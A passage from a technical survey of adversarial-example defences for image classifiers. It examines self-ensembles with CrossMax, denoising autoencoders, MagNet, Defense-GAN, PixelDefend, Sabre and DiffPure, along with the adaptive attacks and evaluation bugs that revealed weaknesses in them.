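The defence shrinks a 32 × 32 picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, scales the small copies back up, and stacks them with the full-resolution version. The network receives all four as 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which makes constant tiny movements and sees most of a scene blurred. Their main model is a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced its first and last layers and trained it further at a low learning rate.

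They then trained a linear classifier on the signals in each intermediate layer. When they changed a picture so that the final layer gave a wrong answer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still gave the right one. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on late ones. So they treated the layers as an ensemble, which they call a self-ensemble. However, these tests attacked only one layer at a time, and DVERGE had already shown that ensemble members can resist each other's adversarial examples and still be fooled by an attack on all of them at once.

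### CrossMax by hand

If an ensemble averages its members' logits, an attacker can win by making one member extremely confident in a wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a combining rule, CrossMax, to prevent this. They borrowed the idea from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extreme bid does not set the price. The rule has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its favourite class now scores 0 and the others score less.
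2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores, or the k-th highest if the members are layers of unequal quality. The class with the highest result wins.

Here are three layers classifying a picture of a cat, after an attacker has made layer C very confident that it shows a truck. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and truck.

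| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −1, −4 |
| B | 4, 3, 2 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, 0, −2 |
| C | 0, 2, 14 | −14, −12, 0 | −14, −11, 0 |
| Combined | Average: 3, 2.7, 5.7 | | Median: 0, −1, −2 |

The average answers "truck", while CrossMax answers "cat". The rule does what its designers wanted, but it also does something odd to the gradient. Suppose the attacker now wants the answer "dog" and can change only layer B's logit for that class, which starts at 3:

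| Layer B's logit for dog | CrossMax scores (cat, dog, truck) | Answer | Average logit for dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1, −2 | Cat | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, −2 | Tie | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0, −1, −2 | Cat | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0, −2, −2 | Cat | 3.0 |
| 7 | −3, −2, −4 | Dog | 4.0 |

When layer B's logit for "dog" is 3, lowering it raises the score for "dog". Following the gradient therefore leads the attacker to a sharp peak at 2, where "dog" ties with "cat" but does not beat it. To make "dog" win, the attacker has to raise the logit above 6 instead. This happens because step 2 measures each member's logit for a class against the highest logit any member gives that class. The score therefore depends on how closely the members agree about a class as well as on how high their logits for it are. If all the members gave identical logits, every score would be 0 and CrossMax could not distinguish the classes. The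 plain average for "dog" keeps rising as layer B's logit rises, which matters for the attack below.

For self-ensembles, the designers mostly used the third-highest score (k = 3). The exact choice seems unimportant, because results for k = 2 and k = 3 differed by about 1–2% according to the notes to *self ensembling resnet152*, an independent reimplementation.

### Why the claim was credible

The best version, which combined three self-ensembles, had a high clean accuracy of 90.2% on CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also run the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, only at the end and without tuning the defence against it. The best leaderboard entries they cite, both adversarially trained, had 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. In a forum post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, Fort put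 the saving in computation at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The most persuasive evidence was visual. Attacks on an ordinary network usually produce changes that look like noise. With this defence, 400 gradient steps towards "apple" added an edge that divided a pear into two apples, and a cloud became a snowy mountain. Starting from a plain grey square, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which states that a model will be robust if its adversarial examples usually make sense to people.

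The published numbers deserve a closer look, though. The headline figure is the accuracy when the network classifies the attacked images again. The paper also lists the accuracy left after each attack in the suite, and the final count is lower in every row:

| Three self-ensembles combined | Clean accuracy | Headline accuracy under attack | Accuracy left after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
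| CIFAR-10, light adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 48.2% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, light adversarial training | 61.2% | 51.3% | 43.0% |

The likely reason for the gap is that, under new random noise, the network correctly classifies some images that had fooled it during the attack. Re-testing with new noise is a legitimate way to measure a random classifier's accuracy on a given set of images. But AutoAttack usually stops at the first misclassification, and a longer attack could have made many of these images fool the network reliably. On the final count, which is closer to how the leaderboard scores deterministic models, the version without adversarial training does not beat the CIFAR-100 record. The CIFAR-10 figures also come from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four points.

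### Spikes in the loss

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, suspected gradient masking. They plotted the loss around test images and found a surface full of spikes. They also ran the unit test of Zimmermann and colleagues, which checks whether an attack can find a planted adversarial example. The pass rate was 60%, below the required 95%. They attributed the problem to both the defence's randomness and its way of combining the layers.

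Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. Their argument rests on a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, which kept 57.8% accuracy under attack with the full CrossMax rule and 39.1% when they replaced its last step with a plain mean. They reasoned that removing the last step should have caused a critical loss of robustness if that step had been masking the gradient.

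This is weak evidence, because the simplified version still had the random noise and shifts and both subtractions, including the one that reversed the gradient in the example above. A 19-point drop is also large for a change only in how the same members are combined. Another of their experiments gives similar reason for doubt. An ensemble of ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks, all brittle, kept 4% accuracy under attack at 4/255 with neither subtraction and 22% with both. The members were no more robust, so CrossMax had either exploited real differences between them or made the attack worse, and only a better attack could show which.

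### The attack, step by step

Zhang and colleagues built that attack from standard parts. They tested it on 100 images, with ten runs, at the usual budget of 8/255. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Accuracy | What the step deals with |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | – |
| Long run of PGD | 54.0% | Too short a search |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | CrossMax's misleading gradient |
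| EOT | 27.5% | Random noise, shifts and colour changes |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | What remained of a poor search |

On CIFAR-100, the complete attack lowered accuracy from 48% to 14%.

The longer search helped a little, but the attack was still following the gradient of CrossMax itself.

The largest single drop, 21 points, came from replacing CrossMax with an average in the copy used to make the images. The copy kept the network and all its layer classifiers. An average responds to every layer at every step, whereas a median or third-highest score responds to only a few, and to different ones as the attack proceeds. The finished images were then tested on the real defence, and they transferred well.

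Averaging over the random draws with EOT removed only another five points, but the randomness may still have hindered the attack more than this suggests. A long run of PGD gets new noise at every step, so it already roughly averages over many draws, and the contribution of each repair depends on the order in which the attacker makes them. Tuning then removed 16 points, more than EOT did, which shows how much can depend on routine choices in the search.

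With only 100 images, the standard error from the choice of images is about five points at 54% and three at 11.3%, so the last figure is compatible with about 5% to 18% on the whole test set. Some of the smaller steps might look different on other images, but the fall from 61.8% to 11.3% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### The bug in the first version

The first version of the report, from November 2024, had put accuracy near zero. Fort tried and failed to reproduce this before the NeurIPS conference that December. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes what he found in the attackers' code.

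The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code kept every pixel within 8/255 of the image that the round started from. But each new round started from the previous round's output, so the total change could exceed the 8/255 limit. Fort measured a largest change of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Tramèr apologised for it publicly two days later.

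This error made the defence look weaker than it was, and one line of code comparing the finished image with the original would have caught it. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack, added a notice about the bug, and now use one script to generate the adversarial images and another to evaluate them, so an error in the attack's own bookkeeping no longer affects the result unnoticed.

Fort maintains that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. He attacked a version that uses all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, which he calls significantly stronger than the demonstration model that Zhang and colleagues tested, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This does not conflict with their 14%, since both the model and the attack were different. Fort designed the defence himself, and his figure is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack. Even at face value, the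 figure is less than half the 48% originally claimed for the best version.

### Pictures that look right

Fort's other objection is that some of the successful attacks changed what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model did. If such cases were common, a perturbation budget of 8/255 would be too large for these datasets, and no classifier could be expected to score 100%. But two images and a short list of answers cannot show how common they are, and CIFAR pictures are so small and blurred that some are ambiguous even before an attack. Fort does not report how the audience labelled the unaltered versions.

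There were good reasons to think that human-looking perturbations are evidence of robustness. Researchers first noticed them in adversarially trained networks, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks to have gradients that point towards realistic images of each class. Robustness rose substantially, even though the training used no adversarial examples.

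Under the corrected attack, this defence misclassifies nearly nine in ten CIFAR-10 images even though its gradients look meaningful to people, so such gradients do not guarantee robustness. The results of Ganz and colleagues can still hold for networks trained their way, but inspecting how the perturbations look cannot replace testing a defence with an attack.

An experiment in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own paper may help explain why. They also attacked ordinary, undefended image models, using a perturbation made by summing layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adding noise and random shifts during the search. The results again looked like the target. With CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, a single full-resolution perturbation looked like noise, while the full method produced recognisable buildings of Cambridge. The network was the same in both cases, so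 the search method caused the difference. The defence builds much the same method into the classifier. Its noise and shifts suppress fine patterns, so a gradient followed for hundreds of steps favours broad shapes. The demonstrations also allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the limit in the robustness claim. They show what the model responds to when the attacker can change the picture that much, but reveal little about the smaller changes that fool it.

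*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a compatible explanation, which is that such gradients come from a network's resistance to changes that make an image less realistic. A network can resist most such changes and still be vulnerable to a few that an attacker has searched for.

Researchers still use the appearance of gradients to judge robustness. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that compares the outlines in an image with those in the gradient, and needs only one gradient per image. Across 38 models, the score matched attack results on which of two models was more robust in 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues present it as a preliminary check that takes little compute, and say that no general theoretical link to robustness has yet been found. Such a score could be wrong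 about a defence whose gradients look convincing for reasons other than robustness.

### What is left of the defence

Ordinary networks usually fall to about zero accuracy at this budget, while the tested models kept 11% or 14% without adversarial training. The noisy copies and extra layers may therefore provide a little real robustness, unless a better attack brings these models to about zero too.

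Zhang and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained versions, so their robustness remains unsettled. The published figures of 78% and 51% need the same scrutiny before anyone relies on them. The designers trained these versions on one-step FGSM examples, and such training can itself cause masking. CrossMax or the noise may also have weakened the training, as the broken gradient did for k-winners-take-all.

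The designers' case for the rest of the work is stronger, because much of it does not depend on robustness. Their multi-resolution search turns existing classifiers into simple image generators, and it makes adversarial images that transfer unusually well. They used open copies of CLIP to alter a photograph of a turtle by up to 30/255, and three of the four commercial AI systems they tried identified it as a cannon. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) develops the generator further, producing pictures from written prompts without training a generative model. It optimises the pixels against three CLIP models for 100 steps, with the same mixture of resolutions, noise and shifts.

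## Cleaning the image first: autoencoders and generative networks

The defences in the last three sections change the classifier or combine several classifiers. A purifier leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches it. One purifier can work with many classifiers, and the classifiers don't need retraining. But most purifiers are neural networks, so a white-box attacker can treat the purifier as the first layers of a longer network.

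### How a denoising autoencoder works

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which turns an image into a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an image. For MNIST, the encoder might reduce 784 pixel values to 128 numbers. The code cannot record every detail of every possible image, so the network has to learn what digits usually look like.

A denoising autoencoder also learns to repair damage. For each training image xᵢ, the defender makes a corrupted copy x̃ᵢ, for example by adding random noise, and adjusts the weights to minimise

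(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(E(x̃ᵢ))‖²

The loss compares the output with the clean image, so the network cannot do well by copying its input.

Most ways of filling in 784 pixels look like static. Pictures of digits occupy only a thin region among them, which researchers call the manifold of natural images. An adversarial perturbation tends to move an image off this manifold, so a network that has learned to output digits should defend against it by moving the image back. However, the autoencoder only learns to handle the kinds of corruption in its training data, and may behave quite differently on an image designed to exploit it.

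### Differentiating through the purifier

Let g be the purifier and f the classifier. The defended model is f(g(x)), and the chain rule gives its gradient:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), taken at u = g(x)

The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how fast each pixel of the cleaned image changes with each pixel of the original. For MNIST it has more than 600,000 entries, but backpropagation computes its product with the classifier's gradient without writing the table out. If the cleaner g is an ordinary neural network, the attacker can run PGD on g and the classifier together as if they were one network. The attacker needs BPDA only when g has no useful derivative.

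A two-pixel example shows what a purifier can achieve. Suppose both pixels are equal in every natural image, and the purifier replaces each pixel with their average. The classifier receives pixel values u₁ and u₂, computes s = 3u₁ − 2u₂ − 0.45, and labels the image "cat" if s is positive. The original image is (0.5, 0.5).

| Change to the pixels | Score without purifier | Score with purifier |
|---|---|---|
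| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −0.02, +0.02 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| −0.06, −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

An attack on the classifier alone uses the classifier's gradient, (3, −2), and so darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. The purifier removes this change completely. But when the attacker differentiates through the purifier, both entries of the gradient are ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5. The attacker then darkens both pixels, and the purifier leaves that change in place.

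This purifier does help, because the attacker must change each pixel by just over 0.05 instead of just over 0.01. But a test that used only the first attack would make the model look impossible to fool. A purifier can also make the model easier to fool. If it magnified an equal change to both pixels sixfold near this image, the attacker would need a change of only about 0.0083, less than without a purifier.

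### Attackers who do not know about the autoencoder

Autoencoders defend very well against attacks that don't take them into account. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal, 2018) tested two defences on a small MNIST classifier, whose accuracy fell from 98.00% to 2.55% under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25. Passing the images through a denoising autoencoder restored accuracy to 95.96%, while giving the classifier a code of 40 numbers instead of the image restored it to 46.29%.

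The attacker knew nothing about either defence. Sahay and colleagues left out the full white-box case because they considered it highly unlikely that an attacker would know so much. These are their average accuracies for budgets between 0 and 0.5:

| Defence | Attack built on the same classifier design | Attack built on a different design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.76% | 18.54% |
| Best short code | 51.09% | 48.62% |
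| Denoising autoencoder | 95.55% | 78.37% |
| Autoencoder, then short code | 96.27% | 79.88% |

The denoiser did worse against the attacker who knew less about the classifier, probably because it was trained on FGSM images made against the first classifier design and had partly learned to undo the perturbations that design produces. The 95.55% average is also too high to reflect the strongest possible attack, since a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image grey.

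### An early warning

Researchers knew almost from the start that this approach had a weakness. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained autoencoders to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals and to leave clean digits unchanged. The classifiers got nearly all the adversarial digits wrong without cleaning, but at most 9.2% wrong with it, even when the autoencoder had trained on attacks against a different network. An autoencoder trained to remove only random noise worked almost as well.

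Gu and Rigazio then treated each autoencoder and its classifier as one network and attacked that. The table gives the average distortion, their measure of the size of the change:

| Classifier | Errors on the old adversarial images after cleaning | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, autoencoder and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
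| Built on autoencoder features | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The new attacks needed smaller changes than the old ones. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots because its training did not take the classification task into account. The distortions are only upper bounds on the smallest change that would fool the network, so they do not prove that the combined network was more fragile. But they show that repairing old adversarial images almost perfectly is very weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

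They concluded that defenders should train the whole network together, and proposed a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in the layer before. For the smallest network, the penalty raised the distortion from 0.084 to 0.107 and the error on clean images from 1.8% to 2.3%. The attack still succeeded on every image.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, accepted that a white-box attacker would win and tried to keep part of the defence secret instead. MagNet uses autoencoders trained only on clean images, and it handles an image in two stages:

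1. Detectors reject the image if it looks unnatural. One kind measures the reconstruction error, ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae is an autoencoder. Another compares the classifier's probabilities for x and for ae(x).
2. If no detector objects, a reformer passes the image through an autoencoder and gives the result to the classifier.

The detectors and the reformer complement each other. Images that fool the classifier with high confidence tend to have large perturbations, which the detectors catch. Smaller perturbations get past the detectors, but the reformer often removes them. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen found that MagNet did worse against attacks of medium confidence, where neither stage worked at its best, but it still rejected or correctly classified more than 80% of those images.

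Against attackers who knew only the classifier, MagNet's accuracy was at least 92.0% on ten MNIST attacks and at least 76.3% on ten CIFAR-10 attacks. Four of the MNIST attacks were very easy tests, with l-infinity budgets of 0.005 or 0.01, at most a thirtieth of the usual 0.3. Even the undefended classifier's accuracy on them was between 72.0% and 96.8%. The Carlini-Wagner attacks were a harder test, because they reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

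Meng and Chen's main claim was about a grey-box attacker, who knows everything about the defence except the weights of its autoencoders. They trained eight autoencoders with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random as the reformer. Accuracy on adversarial images was about 0% when the reformer was the autoencoder used to build them, above 90% when it was any other, and about 81% when it was picked at random.

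That 81% is 7/8 of 92.5%, because an attacker who prepares for one autoencoder out of eight guesses right one time in eight. The attacker in this test never tried to fool several autoencoders at once, and stopped as soon as the image crossed the decision boundary, which produces images that transfer poorly. Randomised ensembles also looked strong in early tests, until someone searched for a perturbation that fooled several members.

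### Fooling MagNet without its weights

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), the attackers respected the grey-box rule. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of which the defender used, and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ is a reformer, and ℓ is the logit loss for the chosen wrong class. Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ its threshold, so the last term is zero once the image passes every detector. Carlini and Wagner also left a margin for error by requiring the wrong class's logit to exceed every other by at least 1, and by setting their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for MagNet's.

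An image that fools 32 autoencoders is likely to fool another one trained in the same way. The attack reached a randomly chosen wrong class on at least 99% of images. Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a similar purifier that learns to clean FGSM images. Here they knew the weights, so they simply differentiated through the purifier. These are the average l2 changes:

| Defence | Dataset | Success | Change without defence | Change with defence |
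|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The defences made attacks somewhat harder, but attacks still needed only small changes to the image. APE-GAN even moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. The attack had produced perturbations that the purifier magnifies, as in the two-pixel example.

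A defender who relies on secret weights should test against transfer attacks built on a copy of the whole defence, because attacks built on the classifier alone are a much weaker test.

### Denoisers guided by the classifier

A denoiser that minimises pixel error can still leave a harmful perturbation behind. In the linear example near the start, a perturbation of 8/255 lowered the score by 0.96. If a denoiser removed three quarters of it from every pixel, the picture would look almost perfect, but the score would still be 0.24 too low. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in deep networks, called error amplification, in which each layer amplifies the remaining perturbation.

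Their solution was to judge the cleaned image x̂ by its effect on the classifier. In the form given in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the training loss is

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where f_l is the output of layer l of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. One version compares the features from the last convolutional layer and another compares the logits. A third uses the ordinary classification loss, which requires labels. According to *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019), the guided denoiser has the same architecture as the version trained on pixel error, and only the loss differs.

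The guided denoiser won a defence competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by a large margin, and its designers claimed that it made classifiers more robust to white-box attacks. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reports that ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

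Masked gradients did not contribute to this failure. The designers' training method already sends gradients back through the classifier into the denoiser, and an attacker only has to carry them through to the pixels. Since an unmodified attack was enough, the original evaluation cannot have included a competent attack on the complete model. Winning the competition showed only that the denoiser could resist the attacks entered there.

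The same paper broke Pixel Deflection, a purifier that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Replacing pixels is not differentiable, so this attack used BPDA, and accuracy again fell to 0%. The attack produced its chosen label for 97% of images, counting an image as a success only if it received that label in at least nine of ten runs.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the guided denoiser as improving robustness to white-box attacks, seven years after ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Readers who find a defence in a survey should look for later attacks on it before relying on the reported figures.

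### PixelDefend

PixelDefend replaces the autoencoder with PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. PixelDefend goes through the image pixel by pixel and chooses the most probable values within a fixed distance of the input. The result approximates the most probable image within that distance, and an ordinary classifier then labels it.

The designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, without adversarial training. They dismissed an attack on the complete model because differentiating through so many steps would take too much computation and the gradient would vanish. Athalye and colleagues avoided that calculation with BPDA, using the identity function as the stand-in, and accuracy fell to 9%.

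The identity approximates PixelDefend particularly well because the purifier limits how far each pixel can move, which keeps g(x) close to x. Athalye and colleagues also placed PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network and found the combination no more robust than the network alone.

### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

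To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the generated image closest to it:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

It starts from ten random values of z, takes 200 gradient steps from each, and classifies the best G(z*). The classifier never receives x itself, so in principle a perturbation that the generator cannot reproduce has no effect.

Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracy between 91.6% and 98.9% for Defense-GAN on MNIST under white-box attacks. They found that MagNet's accuracy was only 2% to 4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and attributed Defense-GAN's advantage to its search. An attacker can differentiate through MagNet's autoencoder in one pass, but has to trace the gradient back through all 200 steps of Defense-GAN's search.

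They concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust, because one classifier's accuracy under white-box FGSM was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200. But much of this apparent gain may come from better reconstruction, since a short search also produces worse copies of clean images. Without any attack, another classifier's accuracy was 92.7% with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200.

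Their own results also contained a sign of masked gradients. These are the accuracies of Defense-GAN under FGSM on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. For the transfer attack, the attacker built the images on a substitute network, and the table shows the more successful of two substitutes:

| Classifier | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 91.4% |
| B | 95.6% | 88.4% |
| C | 98.9% | 92.2% |
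| D | 98.0% | 91.6% |

The attacker with less knowledge did more damage to all four classifiers. Athalye and colleagues noticed, as another sign of gradient masking, that the designers' Carlini-Wagner attack caused misclassification at most 30% of the time even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### An ideal search and a real one

Athalye and colleagues first attacked an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the generated image closest to its input. They used the change of variables described earlier, searching over z for a generated image that is close to x and fools the classifier. The idealised defence would return such an image unchanged. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average l2 change 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. So the generator can produce adversarial examples, and restricting the classifier to generated images does not make it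 robust.

The same images failed against the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search often found a different generated image, which the classifier labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%. They allowed an l2 change of about 4.0, nearly three times the average needed to fool an undefended classifier.

That was the best published attack for a time, and Carlini presented a complete break as an open challenge. The 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) solved it by combining the search over z with EOT. The attacker maximises

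the average over random directions τ of ℓ′( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖ )

while keeping G(z) within the budget around x. Here ℓ′ is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, and σ sets how far the random shifts reach. Each step averages over 100 shifts. The attacker is no longer looking for a single adversarial image but for a whole neighbourhood of them, so that Defense-GAN's search still returns a misclassified image if it ends up slightly to one side.

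At the same budget, accuracy fell from 55% to 3%, although Defense-GAN used a much longer search in that test than its designers recommended. With the original 200 steps, its output varied more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%. The 55% that older papers quote is therefore out of date.

Jalal and colleagues also used a generative model to train a classifier instead of to clean its input. Their attack searches for two similar generated images that the classifier labels differently, and they added such pairs to adversarial training on MNIST. At an l2 budget of 1.5, their classifier's accuracy under PGD was 96.3%, compared with 91.9% for TRADES. At a budget of 2.5, the figures were 95.2% and 69.6%. Their classifier's small drop in accuracy is suspicious because it was trained only at 1.5. They report only PGD results for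 this network, and an attack that doesn't use gradients would help rule out gradient masking.

### Several denoisers and several classifiers

If one denoiser misses some perturbations, a defender may hope that several different ones will catch them. Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, combined a team of denoisers with a team of classifiers in a system called MODEF. It works as follows:

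1. Train denoising autoencoders in different ways, for example with different kinds of noise.
2. Form teams whose members tend to fail on different images, and choose one team when an image arrives.
3. Classify every denoised version of the image. If most versions get the same label, pass one of them on, and otherwise flag the image as an attack.
4. Check the label with a second team, made up of different classifiers, which can correct it.

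Chow and colleagues illustrate the idea with six attacks on one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog. A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise repaired three of the six images, and one trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, repaired five. But the attacks targeted the original classifier, so the example shows only how the denoisers differ on perturbations not designed to fool them.

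The paper limits its claims to black-box attacks, and its results should not be cited as evidence of white-box robustness. A white-box attacker already has the tools for such a system. With denoisers gᵢ, classifiers fⱼ and a chosen wrong class t, the attacker can minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ L(fⱼ(gᵢ(x + δ)), t)

An attacker who aims for a single wrong class also avoids rejection, as with other ensembles that reject images when their members disagree. If the system picks its team at random, the attacker averages over the possible teams. A similar attack defeated MagNet by fooling autoencoders that the attacker had never seen. A larger and more varied team might force the attacker to change the image more, but measuring how much more would require a joint attack of this kind.

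### Sabre

Sabre, a defence that filters and reconstructs an image before classifying it, appeared at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Researchers had known for years how to attack such defences. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, still found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's evaluation and traced them to a bug in the code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

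The designers responded with a new version, and then two more. Carlini broke each of them with a very small change:

| Version | Change to the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Corrected one line | 0% robust accuracy |
| Second, with a component not in the paper | Corrected another line | Below the baseline |
| Third | Switched off one line during the attack | 0% robust accuracy |
| Fourth, with further new components | Added a minus sign to an attack setting | Broken again |

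Each revision created a different defence, so the results for the previous version no longer applied. Athalye and colleagues had warned in 2018 that blocking one attack does not make a defence robust, and that anyone who changes a defence after an evaluation has to design a new adaptive attack against it. For Sabre, even checking the existing attack code for errors would have exposed the problem before publication.

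## Cleaning the image with diffusion models

An attacker can differentiate through an autoencoder in one pass. A diffusion model takes many passes to clean an image and adds fresh random noise along the way, so its gradient takes much more computation and is easy to get wrong. Partly for this reason, the high robustness figures published for diffusion purifiers stood for longer than those for earlier purifiers.

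### DiffPure

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove noise. It trains on pictures with random noise mixed in, from barely visible to pure static, by predicting the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at a time.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a purifier called DiffPure. It works in three steps:

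1. Mix noise into the image x to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, where n is Gaussian noise. The noise level t* runs from 0 to 1, and α falls from 1 to almost 0 as t* rises.
2. Run the model's denoising steps from t* back to 0. On CIFAR-10, t* is 0.1, which takes 100 steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Neither network needs to train on adversarial examples. The defender only has to choose t*. A larger t* adds more noise, which hides more of both the perturbation and the picture. In tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

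Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but the perturbation can still affect the classifier after the noise is added. At t* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1, more than five times the budget of 8/255. Yet in the linear example near the start, a perturbation of 8/255 moves the score by 0.96, while noise of this size typically moves it by only 0.09. The denoising steps therefore have to remove the perturbation.

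In the first results, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 under AutoAttack with 20 random draws per gradient (EOT). The best comparable network adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

### Three obstacles to the gradient

The first obstacle is memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the activations of every layer, and one hundred runs of a deep network amount to thousands of layers. Attackers without enough memory often used BPDA instead, with the identity function as a stand-in for the diffusion process. The identity approximates such a long process poorly, so the attack is weak and makes the defence look strong.

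Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which keeps only the final image and reconstructs the earlier ones by solving the denoising equation in reverse. The reconstruction is exact for infinitely small steps, but finite steps introduce errors. Suppose each denoising step enlarges a value by 10% and each reverse step shrinks it by 10%. After one step each way, a value of 1 comes back as 0.99, and after ten steps each way it comes back as 0.90. Because of these errors, the attacker differentiates the network at images that never occurred during purification, and the resulting gradient can point in the wrong direction.

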